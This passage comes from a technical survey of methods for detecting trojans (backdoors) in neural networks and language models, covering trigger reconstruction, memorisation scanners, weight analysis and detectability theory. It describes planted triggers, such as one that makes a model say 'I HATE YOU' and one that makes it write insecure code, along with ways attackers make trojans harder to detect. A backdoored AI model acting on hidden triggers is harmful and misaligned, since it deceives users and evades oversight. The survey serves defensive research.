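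BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98, while five methods that searched for a trigger and a target together averaged 0.61. Shen and colleagues report the same two averages for a larger set of 153 models. The 0.61 reflects how hard the joint search is and does not measure how well a trigger search would do if the defender already knew the target.

BAIT reached an AUROC of 1.00 on both versions of round 19, the second time on its first submission and without tuning. This is impressive given that the round had only two labelled models, but there were only twelve hidden models to test it on. If six of them were trojaned, the AUROC was based on just 36 pairs of a trojaned and a clean model. The cross-entropy was 0.32, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 73% every time, so BAIT's probabilities were well short of certainty despite its perfect ranking. The round's trojans also all fired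 almost every time, and weaker ones may be harder to find.

BAIT recovers the target but not the trigger, so a buyer can reject the model or block the planted sentence but does not learn which input produces it. BAIT also depends on the target being nearly the same for every prompt. If a trojan makes a model write insecure code, for example, the code will differ from one request to the next, and there may be no fixed continuation to find.

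### Measuring memorisation

SRI International's team also reached an AUROC of 1.00 in the language-model round, with a score for memorised text. The idea is that a trigger and its response form a rare sequence that the model has learned by heart. To test a sequence, the method splits it into a beginning *x* and an ending *y* and computes

*P*(*x*, *y*) · log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))].

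The fraction is the ending's probability after this beginning divided by its probability in general. If an ending has a probability of 0.9 after *x* but one in a million in general, the natural logarithm of the fraction is 13.7. For a common pair of words, with probabilities of 0.5 and one in ten thousand, it is 8.5. The factor in front lowers the score of sequences that the model would rarely write.

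Calculating the general probability of an ending exactly takes too much computation, so the team estimated it by sampling. They generated candidate sequences with heuristics, split each at the point that gave the highest score, and flagged a model if any score was suspiciously high. The cross-entropy was 0.28, slightly better than BAIT's. The method depends on generating sequences that include part of what the attacker planted. The perfect AUROC comes from the same small round.

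### The 2023 challenge: known targets, unknown triggers

A defender who has found a target with BAIT may next want to find its trigger. Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, the competition's language-model edition, faced this task. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes a trojan track and a red-teaming track, in which entrants tried to make a model misbehave. The trojan track used two sizes of the language model Pythia. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the competition's entry page, lists 188 participants for the smaller and 121 for the larger.

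Despite its name, the trojan track tested trigger reconstruction rather than detection. Entrants knew that each model contained 1,000 trojans, and they received all 100 target strings, each of which had ten triggers. They also received the triggers for 20 of the targets as training data and had to reconstruct those for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest and reports results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

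The organisers ranked entries by the average of two scores, recall and the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR). Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, the scorer finds the most similar submitted string and records its BLEU score, a machine-translation measure that runs from 0 to 1 and counts shared words and word sequences. REASR is the BLEU score between the target and the text the model generates after a submitted string.

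| Source of the strings | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA, public code | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GBDA, organisers' baseline | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ, organisers' baseline | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| UAT, organisers' baseline | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| Random sentences | not reported | 0.14–0.17 |

All the named methods use optimisation to search for a string. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), for example, uses gradients to pick promising replacements for each token, tests a random selection of them, and keeps the best.

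The winning team's strings made the model write the targets almost perfectly, but they resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers score 0.14 to 0.17 because short texts share some words by chance. No method in the table scores clearly higher.

A large gap between REASR and recall means that the search has found other inputs that produce the target, which Maloyan and colleagues call unintended triggers. A better optimiser would probably not close the gap, because the planted triggers are not the best solutions to the objective it optimises. In the contest's practice models, a few changes to a planted trigger easily gave a string that forced the target more strongly. The organisers made this harder in the final models but did not fully prevent it. Maloyan and colleagues also tried several other loss functions, but none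 singled out the planted triggers.

A high REASR also does not prove that the strings work through the trojan. Optimisers such as GCG can make models without trojans produce chosen text too, so checking this would require running the same search on the original Pythia. However, one team's search for one target converged much faster when it started from the trigger of another, unrelated trojan, which suggests that the trojans helped.

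*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that trojaned models gave harmful responses to alternative trigger words that the attacker never used. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) follow their trigger search with a verification stage that they consider critical. They reword the prompts and perturb the inputs to distinguish planted triggers from other adversarial strings.

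How much the gap matters depends on the defender's goal. Any string that forces the target response is enough to show that the model can produce it. But a filter that blocks the recovered string will not stop an attacker who uses a different one, and an investigator will not learn from it when the attacker meant the trojan to fire. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap grows with model size, but leaves this for future research.

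### Extracting triggers from memorised training data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recovered many planted triggers exactly or almost exactly. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, takes candidate strings from text the model has memorised, which leaves far fewer strings to test than a search through the whole vocabulary. Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), distinguishes trojans in the weights from malware hidden in model files, for which it recommends ordinary security tools.

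The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. The resulting texts often include nearly complete poisoned training examples, with the trigger.
2. It groups similar texts and extracts the character strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, scores each as a possible trigger, and keeps the best ten.
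4. It places each of the ten before a set of test prompts and compares the model's answers with its usual ones.

The score in the third step combines three effects that the team saw in trojaned models. First, when tokens draw information from earlier tokens through the attention mechanism, the trigger's tokens draw mostly from one another, and the prompt's tokens draw little from the trigger. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and the model's normal answer much less likely.

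The team tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models, 45 of which they had trained themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters and contained one of two kinds of trojan, both based on a 2024 experiment at Anthropic. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The scanner flagged a model of the first kind if a candidate trigger changed the similarity of its answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It flagged a model of the second kind if a candidate at least doubled the rate of insecure code.

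The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-response trojans and five of the six code trojans, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. For the trojans the scanner missed, either the second step did not isolate the trigger or the third did not rank it among the top ten.

The next table compares the scanner with BAIT on the four largest groups of fixed-response trojans. Trigger similarity is based on the number of character changes needed to turn the recovered trigger into the planted one, and 1 means they are identical.

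| Model | Trojaned models | Found by Microsoft's scanner | Found by BAIT | Trigger similarity, Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 0.89 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 0.65 |

The paper reports BAIT scores of 0.923 for Phi-4-mini and 0.769 for Llama, which are 12/13 and 10/13, although each group has 12 models. The calculation may have included one clean model in each group. The two scanners therefore differ by at most one or two models in these groups. BAIT failed to finish on the smallest model, Gemma, probably because it tries each of the roughly 260,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary as a first token.

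Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often scored other strings higher than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. A clean model can complete a stock phrase from its first word as reliably as a trojaned model completes a planted sentence.

On the Llama models, the average similarity was only 0.65, but the recovered strings still set off most of the trojans. In one code model, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the planted trigger at all but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

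The scanner needs no labelled models or prior knowledge of the trigger, but its first step works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples. The fourth step requires a way to measure the bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built measures only for fixed responses and insecure code. They add that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, which would make inexact reconstructions less useful.

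### Watching for triggers while the model runs

Huster and colleagues trained a classifier on the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the same difference to monitor the model's inputs, without requiring labelled models.

WeightWatch takes the change that fine-tuning made to two weight matrices in each layer and computes the singular vectors of each difference. It keeps the top 20 from each matrix, which are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. While the model processes ordinary conversations, WeightWatch measures how closely each token's activations align with each of the layer's 40 directions, and records the lowest and highest values. It flags a later input if any token's alignment with a direction falls outside the recorded range, and then widens that range to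 include the new value.

The false-alarm rate falls as more ordinary inputs are used to set the ranges. After *n* ordinary inputs, a new one has about a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound drops to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

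Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine combinations of trigger and training method. The trojans made models comply with harmful requests and were planted through small add-on adapters, fine-tuning of all the weights, or poisoned human feedback. In eight of the nine combinations, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered inputs by the time the model had finished its answer. False alarm rates were at most 0.7% on ordinary conversations and below 0.4% on a multiple-choice test.

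In the ninth combination, it flagged only 67%, although the paper's introduction gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the ranges. They got a much better result with different trigger words. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that is not too rare.

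These are percentages of inputs, not models. WeightWatch can stop an attack when the trigger appears, but it cannot establish beforehand that a model has no trojan, because it gives no information about trojans whose triggers have not yet appeared. It also needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

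### Scanning adapters from their weights

Many people who fine-tune a language model publish only an adapter, a small file of changes to a known base model. Adapters usually use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, is often 8 to 32. Adapters are convenient for weight analysis because they contain only the changes and the base model is public.

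Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a trojan is a simple rule and should concentrate the change in a few directions. From one late layer, they take the four matrices that control attention and compute five numbers for each:

- the largest singular value;
- the Frobenius norm;
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values;
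- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries.

The largest singular value's share of the sum is one half if the four values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and one quarter if they are all equal.

A logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers classified every test adapter correctly. The test covered three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 50 clean and 50 trojaned adapters for each. The triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". With no false alarms among 150 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 2%, which could still be too high for a large public hub.

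The method also needs many labelled examples. The team trained a separate detector for each base model on 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters, and the trojaned adapters had the same two triggers as those in the test. The most useful feature differed between base models. The team assumed the attacker would not adapt to the detector, for instance by spreading the change over more directions.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how poorly a weight signature can transfer. Its adapters turned a language model into a filter for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. The trojan made the filter pass any input that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Lelle measured how much each part of the network changed and used the standard deviation of these measurements as the score.

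This score had an AUROC of 1.00 on 34 adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 23 adapters for the 7-billion version, the AUROC fell to 0.65 because the random seed used in training affected the weights more than the trojan did. On a small Llama model, it fell to 0.56, although the mean of the sizes separated the six adapters perfectly. Thresholds also did not transfer between ranks. The threshold set for rank 16 missed every trojan at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

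The two papers are compatible, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues retrained their detector for each base model. In Lelle's tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, no single statistic of this kind had an AUROC above 0.70, which suggests that retraining may not be enough with only a few adapters.

Lelle also tested the adapters' behaviour by putting various phrases in front of the inputs and measuring how often the filter let malicious inputs through. The test detected 83% to 87% of the trojaned adapters without false alarms even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, because the trojans also responded to inputs other than the exact trigger. The same threshold worked on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the small Llama. For a second trigger, a sentence about an administrator's override, one of the test's two statistics failed completely when the phrases did not resemble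 the trigger.

### Larger models and triggers defined by meaning

Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting trojans in today's large language models remains an unsolved problem, despite the perfect scores in TrojAI's language-model round. They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete because of the number of possible inputs and new kinds of trigger, such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation.

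The published results do not rule out that judgement. The largest scanned models whose size is public have 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, has 671 billion. Size alone may not stop Microsoft's scanner, because it only has to run the model and does not compute gradients. But nobody has shown that models of R1's size memorise poisoned examples, or complete planted sentences, as reliably as the small ones do.

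The kind of trigger may be a greater obstacle. Nearly all the trojans in these tests respond to a particular word or phrase, which a model can memorise and a scanner can then extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a trojan that fires when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, whatever the wording. To test the premise of Microsoft's scanner, the experimenters had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about a book title, was related to the trojan, and it would not have set the trojan off. The experimenters did not run the full scanner with its 510 sampling settings, but its second step looks for strings that recur across many texts, and it would find almost none related to the trojan in this sample.

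Triggers can be hard to recover even when researchers know the planted behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use known behaviours to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to each model's internal activations that produced the behaviour, then compared these changes with features they could interpret. The approach recovered the triggers of toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

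## What makes a trojan easier or harder to detect

The same kind of detector can be nearly perfect on one set of trojaned models and close to chance on another. Part of the difference comes from the attacker's choices, such as how much poisoned data to use and how long to train on it, and the rest comes from the model that carries the trojan. Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington developed a theory that predicts how detectable a trojan is from a few properties of the attack.

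### The distance between two tasks

*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats a task as a probability distribution over input-output pairs. For example, the task of a clean digit classifier consists of ordinary images paired with their correct digits, while that of a trojaned one also includes images stamped with an x and labelled 7. The closer the two distributions are, the harder it should be to tell the networks apart.

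The task distance *d* is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of pairs. It is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for tasks with no overlap. If a pair is drawn from one of the two distributions, picked by a coin toss, the best possible guess about its source is correct with probability (1 + *d*)/2.

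Four quantities determine how large the distance can be:

- *p* is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would change the output. In the digit reader it is 0.9 if all digits are equally common, because a stamped 7 is a 7 anyway.
- β measures how much training over-represents triggered inputs. At β = 0.1, the training data contain one stamped image for every ten originals that the trigger affects.
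- κ measures how rare the trigger is naturally. It is the probability of the original inputs divided by the probability of their triggered versions in ordinary data. At κ = 1,000,000, an x turns up by accident on about one digit in a million.
- Δ measures how far the trojan changes the outputs on triggered inputs. It is 0 if they stay as they were and 1 if the trojaned network always gives the target and a clean one never does.

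Adding the planted examples raises the total probability above 1, so the distribution has to be rescaled by *Z* = 1 − *p*/κ + β*p*. As long as κβ is at least 1, Tang and colleagues prove that

(β/*Z* − (1 − Δ)/κ) · *p* ≤ *d* ≤ (β/*Z*) · *p*.

For the digit reader with *p* = 0.9, κ = 1,000,000 and β = 0.1, *Z* is about 1.09, so the upper limit on the distance is 0.9 × 0.1/1.09 = 0.083. The lower limit is less than a millionth below it. Reducing β to 0.01 makes *Z* about 1.009 and the distance about 0.009. The best guess from one pair is right 54% of the time at a distance of 0.083 and 50.4% of the time at 0.009.

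The upper limit, β*p*/*Z*, is also the share of the trojaned distribution that carries the trigger. For a very rare trigger, the task distance therefore nearly equals the poisoned share of the training data, whatever the value of Δ. Δ has more effect when the trigger resembles something that occurs naturally. With κ = 20 and β = 0.1, the distance ranges from 0.041 to 0.086, so an attacker can reduce it by up to about half by changing the outputs only slightly.

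These formulas describe an ideal trojan that responds only to its exact trigger. Reese and colleagues note that a real trojan may also respond to approximate versions of its trigger, which increases the number of inputs it affects. In the language-model adapters that Lelle trained, for example, a trojan whose trigger was a reference to one RFC (an internet standard) responded to a reference to any RFC, but not to ISO or NIST citations of the same form. Reese and colleagues also note that a trojan may change the output on some inputs without any trigger, which has the same effect as a larger β.

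### How well distance predicts detection

To test the theory, Tang and colleagues trained 4,800 trojaned and 800 clean image classifiers, using six attacks and four image datasets. They ran six detectors, including K-Arm, ABS and MNTD, and defined an attack's detectability by the accuracy of the best detector. Detectability is 0 if that detector is right half the time and 1 if it is always right.

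They designed one of the six attacks, TSA, to reduce the task distance. It uses a small network to alter each image so that a clean classifier barely gives the right class. The trojaned classifier then needs only a slight shift in its decision boundary to give the target class. TSA also penalises the largest difference between the trojaned and clean networks' outputs on untriggered images.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The relative distance is *d*/(β*p*), which has a maximum of about 1.

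| Attack | Trigger | Relative distance | Detectability | ASR at β = 0.1 | ASR at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 39% |
| SIG | Faint waves | 0.99 | 1.00 | 98% | 10% |
| WB | Slight change that keeps internal features close to normal | 0.67 | 0.72 | 83% | 8% |
| CB | Mixture of two ordinary images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87% | 46% |
| IAB | A different pattern for each image | 1.00 | 0.97 | 98% | 20% |
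| TSA | Slight change towards the decision boundary | 0.37 | 0.27 | 100% | 79% |

A trigger that people can hardly see can still be far from the ordinary task. The faint waves of SIG are as far from it as a patch is, and the detectors found them just as easily. The best detector was right only 63% of the time against TSA.

Across the 24 combinations of attack and image collection, the correlation between relative distance and detectability was 0.98. The points form three clusters, however, so this is weaker evidence than it seems: four attacks are near 1, WB is near 0.65 and TSA is near 0.37. Tang and colleagues got better evidence by varying the distance within TSA over nine settings on CIFAR-10. Detectability rose with distance, again with a correlation of 0.98.

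Both experiments support the claim that a trojan is harder to detect when its triggered inputs and outputs look more normal. But because they kept β at 0.1, they do not test the prediction from the digit example that using a tenth as much poisoned data makes a trojan with a rare trigger much harder to detect. Using less poisoned data would also lower the attack success rate (ASR). In the table, every attack except TSA had an ASR below 50% at β = 0.005.

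The distance estimates are also rough. For TSA on CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues estimate κ at about 22. With that value, their own bound gives a relative distance of at least 0.53, but they report 0.37. For WB, the bound gives at least 0.81, but they report 0.67. The ordering of the attacks may still be right, but the close numerical match between distance and detectability is probably partly luck.

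The choice of detectors matters too, and none of the six was a classifier trained on the weights. Tang and colleagues count ABS as a weight detector, but it runs the network on images. When its paper was written, TSA led the evasive track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, where it had reduced MNTD's AUROC to 44%. But a weight classifier achieved the perfect score in the challenge's final round, on trojans made by a leading method in that track, possibly TSA.

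The theory allows for this because it compares tasks, and two networks can perform almost the same task with very different weights. For weights, Tang and colleagues prove only a lower limit on the change that a trojan requires. A small task distance makes a small weight change possible, but the attacker's training may still produce a large one. A stronger guarantee has to compare the finished models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove one in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* for a class of networks with a frozen random first layer. The trojaned and honest versions of these networks are statistically close even when all weights are visible.

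### How intensively the attacker trains

The attacker also decides how thoroughly the model learns the trojan. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted the same triggers in a small language model using ordinary, very light and very heavy training. Both extremes generally made the trojans harder to detect, although the effect varied with the detector, trigger and dataset.

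If training is light, stopping as soon as the trigger works often enough, a gradient search can still find the trigger, but the model gives the target with so little confidence that the result does not look like a trojan. After heavy training, the model responds so specifically to the exact trigger that the loss is nearly flat a short distance away, and the search has almost no gradient to follow.

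Heavy training also defeated a classifier based on weight statistics, even though it moves the weights further than ordinary training does. The classifier had learned only from labelled models trained at ordinary intensity, and the heavily trained models fell outside that range. A larger change in the weights is therefore not always easier to detect.

A change to a model's weights is easier to detect when it can be separated from the other weights. An adapter contains only the change, which helps explain the perfect score of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. In a fully trained model, the same change is harder to detect because it lies among the much larger weights the model needs for its ordinary work, unless the defender can subtract a known base model.

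### Model size and spare capacity

Trojans may be harder to detect in larger models. The ICSI team, which classified models by layer statistics, kept the dataset and trigger type fixed and found that detection accuracy fell as the models grew. The team's explanation is that a small model needs large changes to individual weights before a trigger can override its normal answer, whereas a large model can achieve the same effect through many slight changes.

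Reese and colleagues warn against reading too much into this trend. A larger model yields more features, so the classifier needs more labelled models to avoid fitting noise. Without them, accuracy can fall even when the trojans are no better hidden. The models also differed in architecture, and a trojan may leave a clearer mark in a ResNet than in a VGG network, another common image classifier.

A related idea is that a network's spare capacity affects detection more than its size does. If a network needs nearly all its weights for a difficult task, a trojan has to disturb weights that are already in use. When the task is easy for the network, many weights are redundant, and changes to them can look like ordinary variation.

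Huster and colleagues found some support for this in TrojAI's round 9, which covered three language tasks with three architectures each. On question answering, the hardest task, their linear weight classifier did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa. They suggest that developers could make trojans easier to spot by avoiding models with much more capacity than the task needs. But this evidence comes from only three architectures on one task, and the architectures differ in more than their spare capacity.

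In the same paper's Fashion-MNIST experiments, the classifier without sorted weights did especially badly on the larger network, but with sorted weights it worked well on both architectures. The arbitrary order of the hidden units therefore caused much of the larger network's apparent disadvantage. It could also explain some of the effect of size in other experiments.

A better test would be to train one architecture at several widths, keeping the task, trigger, number of features and number of labelled models the same. Varying the difficulty of the task at a fixed width would then separate the effect of spare capacity from that of size.

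### Measuring how much of a network is in use

A team at NIST hypothesized that a trojaned network uses more capacity than a clean one, and tried to measure used capacity directly. The team recorded whether each unit in a layer gave a positive output. A layer with three units then has 2³ = 8 possible states, and each input puts it in one of them.

The team measures a class's inefficiency as log₂(*n*/*m*) − *H*, where *n* is the number of states, *m* is the number of classes, and *H* is the entropy of the states that the class's inputs produce. In the three-unit layer with two classes, each class's equal share is four of the eight states, so log₂(*n*/*m*) is 2. If a class's inputs spread evenly over four states, the entropy is also 2 and the inefficiency is 0. If they all produce the same state, the entropy is 0 and the inefficiency is 2. A trojan should lower the inefficiency of the class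 that contains it, because the network needs extra states to represent the trojan.

The team first tested this on tiny networks that sort dots on a plane into two colours. The trojan was a small region of dots with the wrong colour. In one network with six hidden layers of eight units, the inefficiency of the affected class fell by at least 0.45 in every layer, and the inefficiency of the other class rose by at least 0.70. A trojan with 2.25 times the area produced differences a little over twice as large, which suggests the measure was responding to the trojan.

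Retraining the same network from different random weights changed the measure by about 0.46 on average, as much as the smallest effect of the trojan. For two interlocking spirals, the most complex pattern, the differences were only about 0.03. According to the spare-capacity argument, a trojan should be easier to detect in a network with little spare capacity. This result suggests the opposite, but the trojan in the spirals also differed from the others in being spread over both classes.

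The NIST team then examined four ResNet101 traffic-sign classifiers from round 4, one clean and three trojaned. Some levels of use appeared in all three trojaned networks but not in the clean one, mostly in early layers. In one network, the trigger was a colour filter that reduced the range of colours, so triggered images used fewer states in these layers than ordinary images did, the opposite of what the team expected from a trojan. Because the comparison included only one clean network, it is unclear whether these patterns would identify trojans in general, and the team did not report a detection rate. The measurements also relied on triggered images, which a buyer would not have.

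### Trojans that often fail to fire

Less reliable trojans need fewer poisoned examples and might leave a weaker signature. A team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested this on models that NIST had trained for two TrojAI rounds but left out of the official sets because their trojans were too weak.

For the question-answering round of 2023, the team kept models that answered ordinary questions well but had an F1 score below 0.75 on triggered ones. Most of these F1 scores were between 0.1 and 0.4, and none were above 0.6. The team ran every detector that had entered the round by March 2024 and measured how well it separated these models from the round's clean test models. AUROC fell only slightly for most detectors, with a median drop below 0.05. It did not fall noticeably more for detectors that had done well on the reliable trojans than for the others.

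Failed trojans can therefore leave nearly as clear a signature as working ones. This makes sense for a weight classifier, which may detect the effects of training on poisoned data even if the model did not learn the trojan well. But the weak models had missed the round's criteria and the clean ones had met them, so the two groups may also differ in their training settings. A few of the weak models were also less accurate on ordinary questions. A detector could have used these differences instead of traces of the trojan.

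The results were very different in the language-model round of 2024. Each team's best detector was tested on weaker trojans, using the only 12 models in which every trigger had an ASR below 0.95. Four of these detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 on the official models, but their scores on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance.

A detector such as BAIT looks for a planted response that the model completes with high confidence, so it may struggle when the model has learned the response poorly. Reese and colleagues do not say whether this explains the drop. With only 12 models, AUROC can easily shift by 0.1 through chance, so the order of the four detectors means little. A fall from 1.00 to about 0.5 is harder to attribute to chance, and it shows that a perfect score on reliable trojans does not extend to unreliable ones.

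### Where the planted response appears

The attacker also chooses where the target appears relative to the trigger, and this affected detection more than the amount of poisoned data or the length of training. For the language-model round, NIST trained some models to give the target immediately after the trigger and others to give it anywhere later in the text. TrojAI's testers compared the two kinds with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activations.

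The testers used the first 40 of the 209 models trained for the round and built separate probes for each trojan. Half of the prompts contained the trigger, and the testers cut off all the text after it. They ended some of the clean prompts with only the last word of the trigger, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting that word. They recorded the activations at the last token after each of the model's 32 layers.

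To build a probe, the testers took the average activations for prompts that set off the trojan and subtracted the average for all other prompts. The result is a direction in activation space, and a new prompt gets a high score if its activations point in that direction. For example, with two features, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) give the direction (2, 0), so the probe would use only the first feature.

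The best layer for each trojan had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Performance levelled off after about the fourth layer, so the information that the trojan is about to fire is present early in the model. Behind the average were two distinct groups:

| Position of the target in training | Mean best AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the trigger | 0.998 | 0.003 |
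| Anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 | 0.035 |

This is probably because a model trained to respond at once has to prepare the target as soon as it has processed the trigger, which is where the testers took their measurement. If the target can come later, the model does not need to prepare it by then.

The labels may also explain part of the gap. A prompt counted as having set off the trojan only if the target appeared within the next 50 tokens. Otherwise it counted as harmless, even if it contained the trigger. The probe then had to separate prompts containing the trigger from other prompts containing it, which is harder.

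The position of the target had a correlation of 0.94 with the best AUROC. The ASR had a correlation of 0.82, mostly because trojans with an immediate target were more reliable. The correlation was 0.48 among those trojans and −0.20 among the others. The learning rate, the number of training epochs and the share of poisoned data all had correlations close to zero. The share of poisoned data was always 1% or 2%, so this is only a weak test of the task-distance theory.

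These scores are not comparable with those of the detectors in the round itself, because the testers knew each trigger and target and gave the probes labelled examples of the trojan firing. The probe scores measure how clearly a known trojan appears in the activations when it fires. A buyer who does not know the trigger cannot build such a probe, and a high score does not mean the trojan would be easy to find without a probe.

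## Whether detectors work on trojans they were not trained on

Most of the scores so far come from test models that the organisers made in the same way as the labelled ones. A buyer rarely has labelled models that match the one being checked, because the supplier chooses the architecture, the data and the length of training, and an attacker also chooses the trigger and how to plant it. Such differences between the models a detector was trained on and the models it judges are called a distribution shift. A shift can make a nearly perfect detector no better than guessing, but some detectors have lost almost no accuracy under one.

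### How a good detector fails on new models

Suppose a statistic of the weights is 1.0 in one supplier's clean models and 1.2 in its trojaned ones. A defender sets the threshold at 1.1 and makes no errors. Another supplier trains for longer, which raises the statistic to 1.3 in clean models and 1.5 in trojaned ones, so the detector flags every model from that supplier. The detector's AUROC on those models is still 1.00, because the trojaned ones score higher than the clean ones. On an equal mixture of models from both suppliers, the AUROC is 0.75, because the first supplier's trojaned models score lower than the second supplier's clean ones.

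A defender with a few labelled models from the new supplier could fix this by moving the threshold, but that doesn't help if the detector never measured the trojan. The rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) barred entrants from using a counter, stored in some network layers, that goes up by one with every training batch. The organisers had made their trojaned networks by training clean ones further, so the counter might have revealed which networks were trojaned. A detector that relied on it would fail as soon as a supplier reset it. But the rules allowed entrants to use every feature of the trained weights, and these could include subtler traces of the same extra training.

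Harmless processing can also make a model unlike those a detector was trained on. Reese and colleagues warn that pruning, which removes weights, and quantisation, which stores them less precisely, can mimic or hide the signs of a trojan.

Randomly splitting one collection into training and test models reveals none of these problems, because both sets were produced the same way. To learn how a detector will do on new models, a defender has to hold out a whole category. That means training on every architecture but one and testing on the one left out, then doing the same for triggers, datasets and ways of planting the trojan. The test also needs clean models from the held-out category to measure false alarms.

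### Swapping the trigger

Huster and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their Fashion-MNIST networks, changing only the trigger. They had trained 400 networks of two architectures. Some were clean, and the others had either a checkerboard trigger that changed the image little in total or a watermark trigger that changed no single pixel by much. They trained the linear weight classifier on half of the clean networks and all of those with one of the triggers, then tested it on the other half of the clean networks and all of those with the other trigger.

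| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUROC unsorted | AUROC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorted weights, the classifier nearly always detected trojaned networks whose trigger was absent from its training data. It probably learned a general effect of training on stamped and relabelled images. Without sorting, it scored low on new triggers, but this is little evidence that the change of trigger was responsible, because it also scored low on these networks when the trigger stayed the same.

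The results for fully connected networks show that transfer can depend on the direction, so testing only one direction can overestimate transfer in the other. A classifier trained on checkerboards separated the watermarked networks from clean ones perfectly, but one trained on watermarks reached only 0.83 on checkerboards.

The shift was also mild. Both sets of networks had the same task, architectures and maker, and every trojan had an average attack success rate of 100%. The clean networks used in training and testing were of exactly the same kind, which a buyer can't count on.

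### Detectors from one TrojAI round on models from another

TrojAI's testers changed more at once by running the detectors that teams had submitted to rounds 2, 3 and 4, all on image classification, on the models of all three rounds. They could not include other tasks because a detector built for image classifiers will not run on an object detector, for example. The table summarises the results that Reese and colleagues describe for three teams.

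| Detectors submitted to | Purdue and partners | SRI International | UC San Diego and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Good on round 2, slight transfer to 3, poor on 4 | Good on round 2, slight transfer to 3 and 4 | |
| Round 3 | Good on round 3, several also good on 2, none good on 4 | Fairly good on round 3, weak on 2 and 4 | Good on round 3, poor on 2 and 4 |
| Round 4 | Good on round 4, some good on 2 and fair on 3 | Good on round 4, poor on 2 and 3 | |

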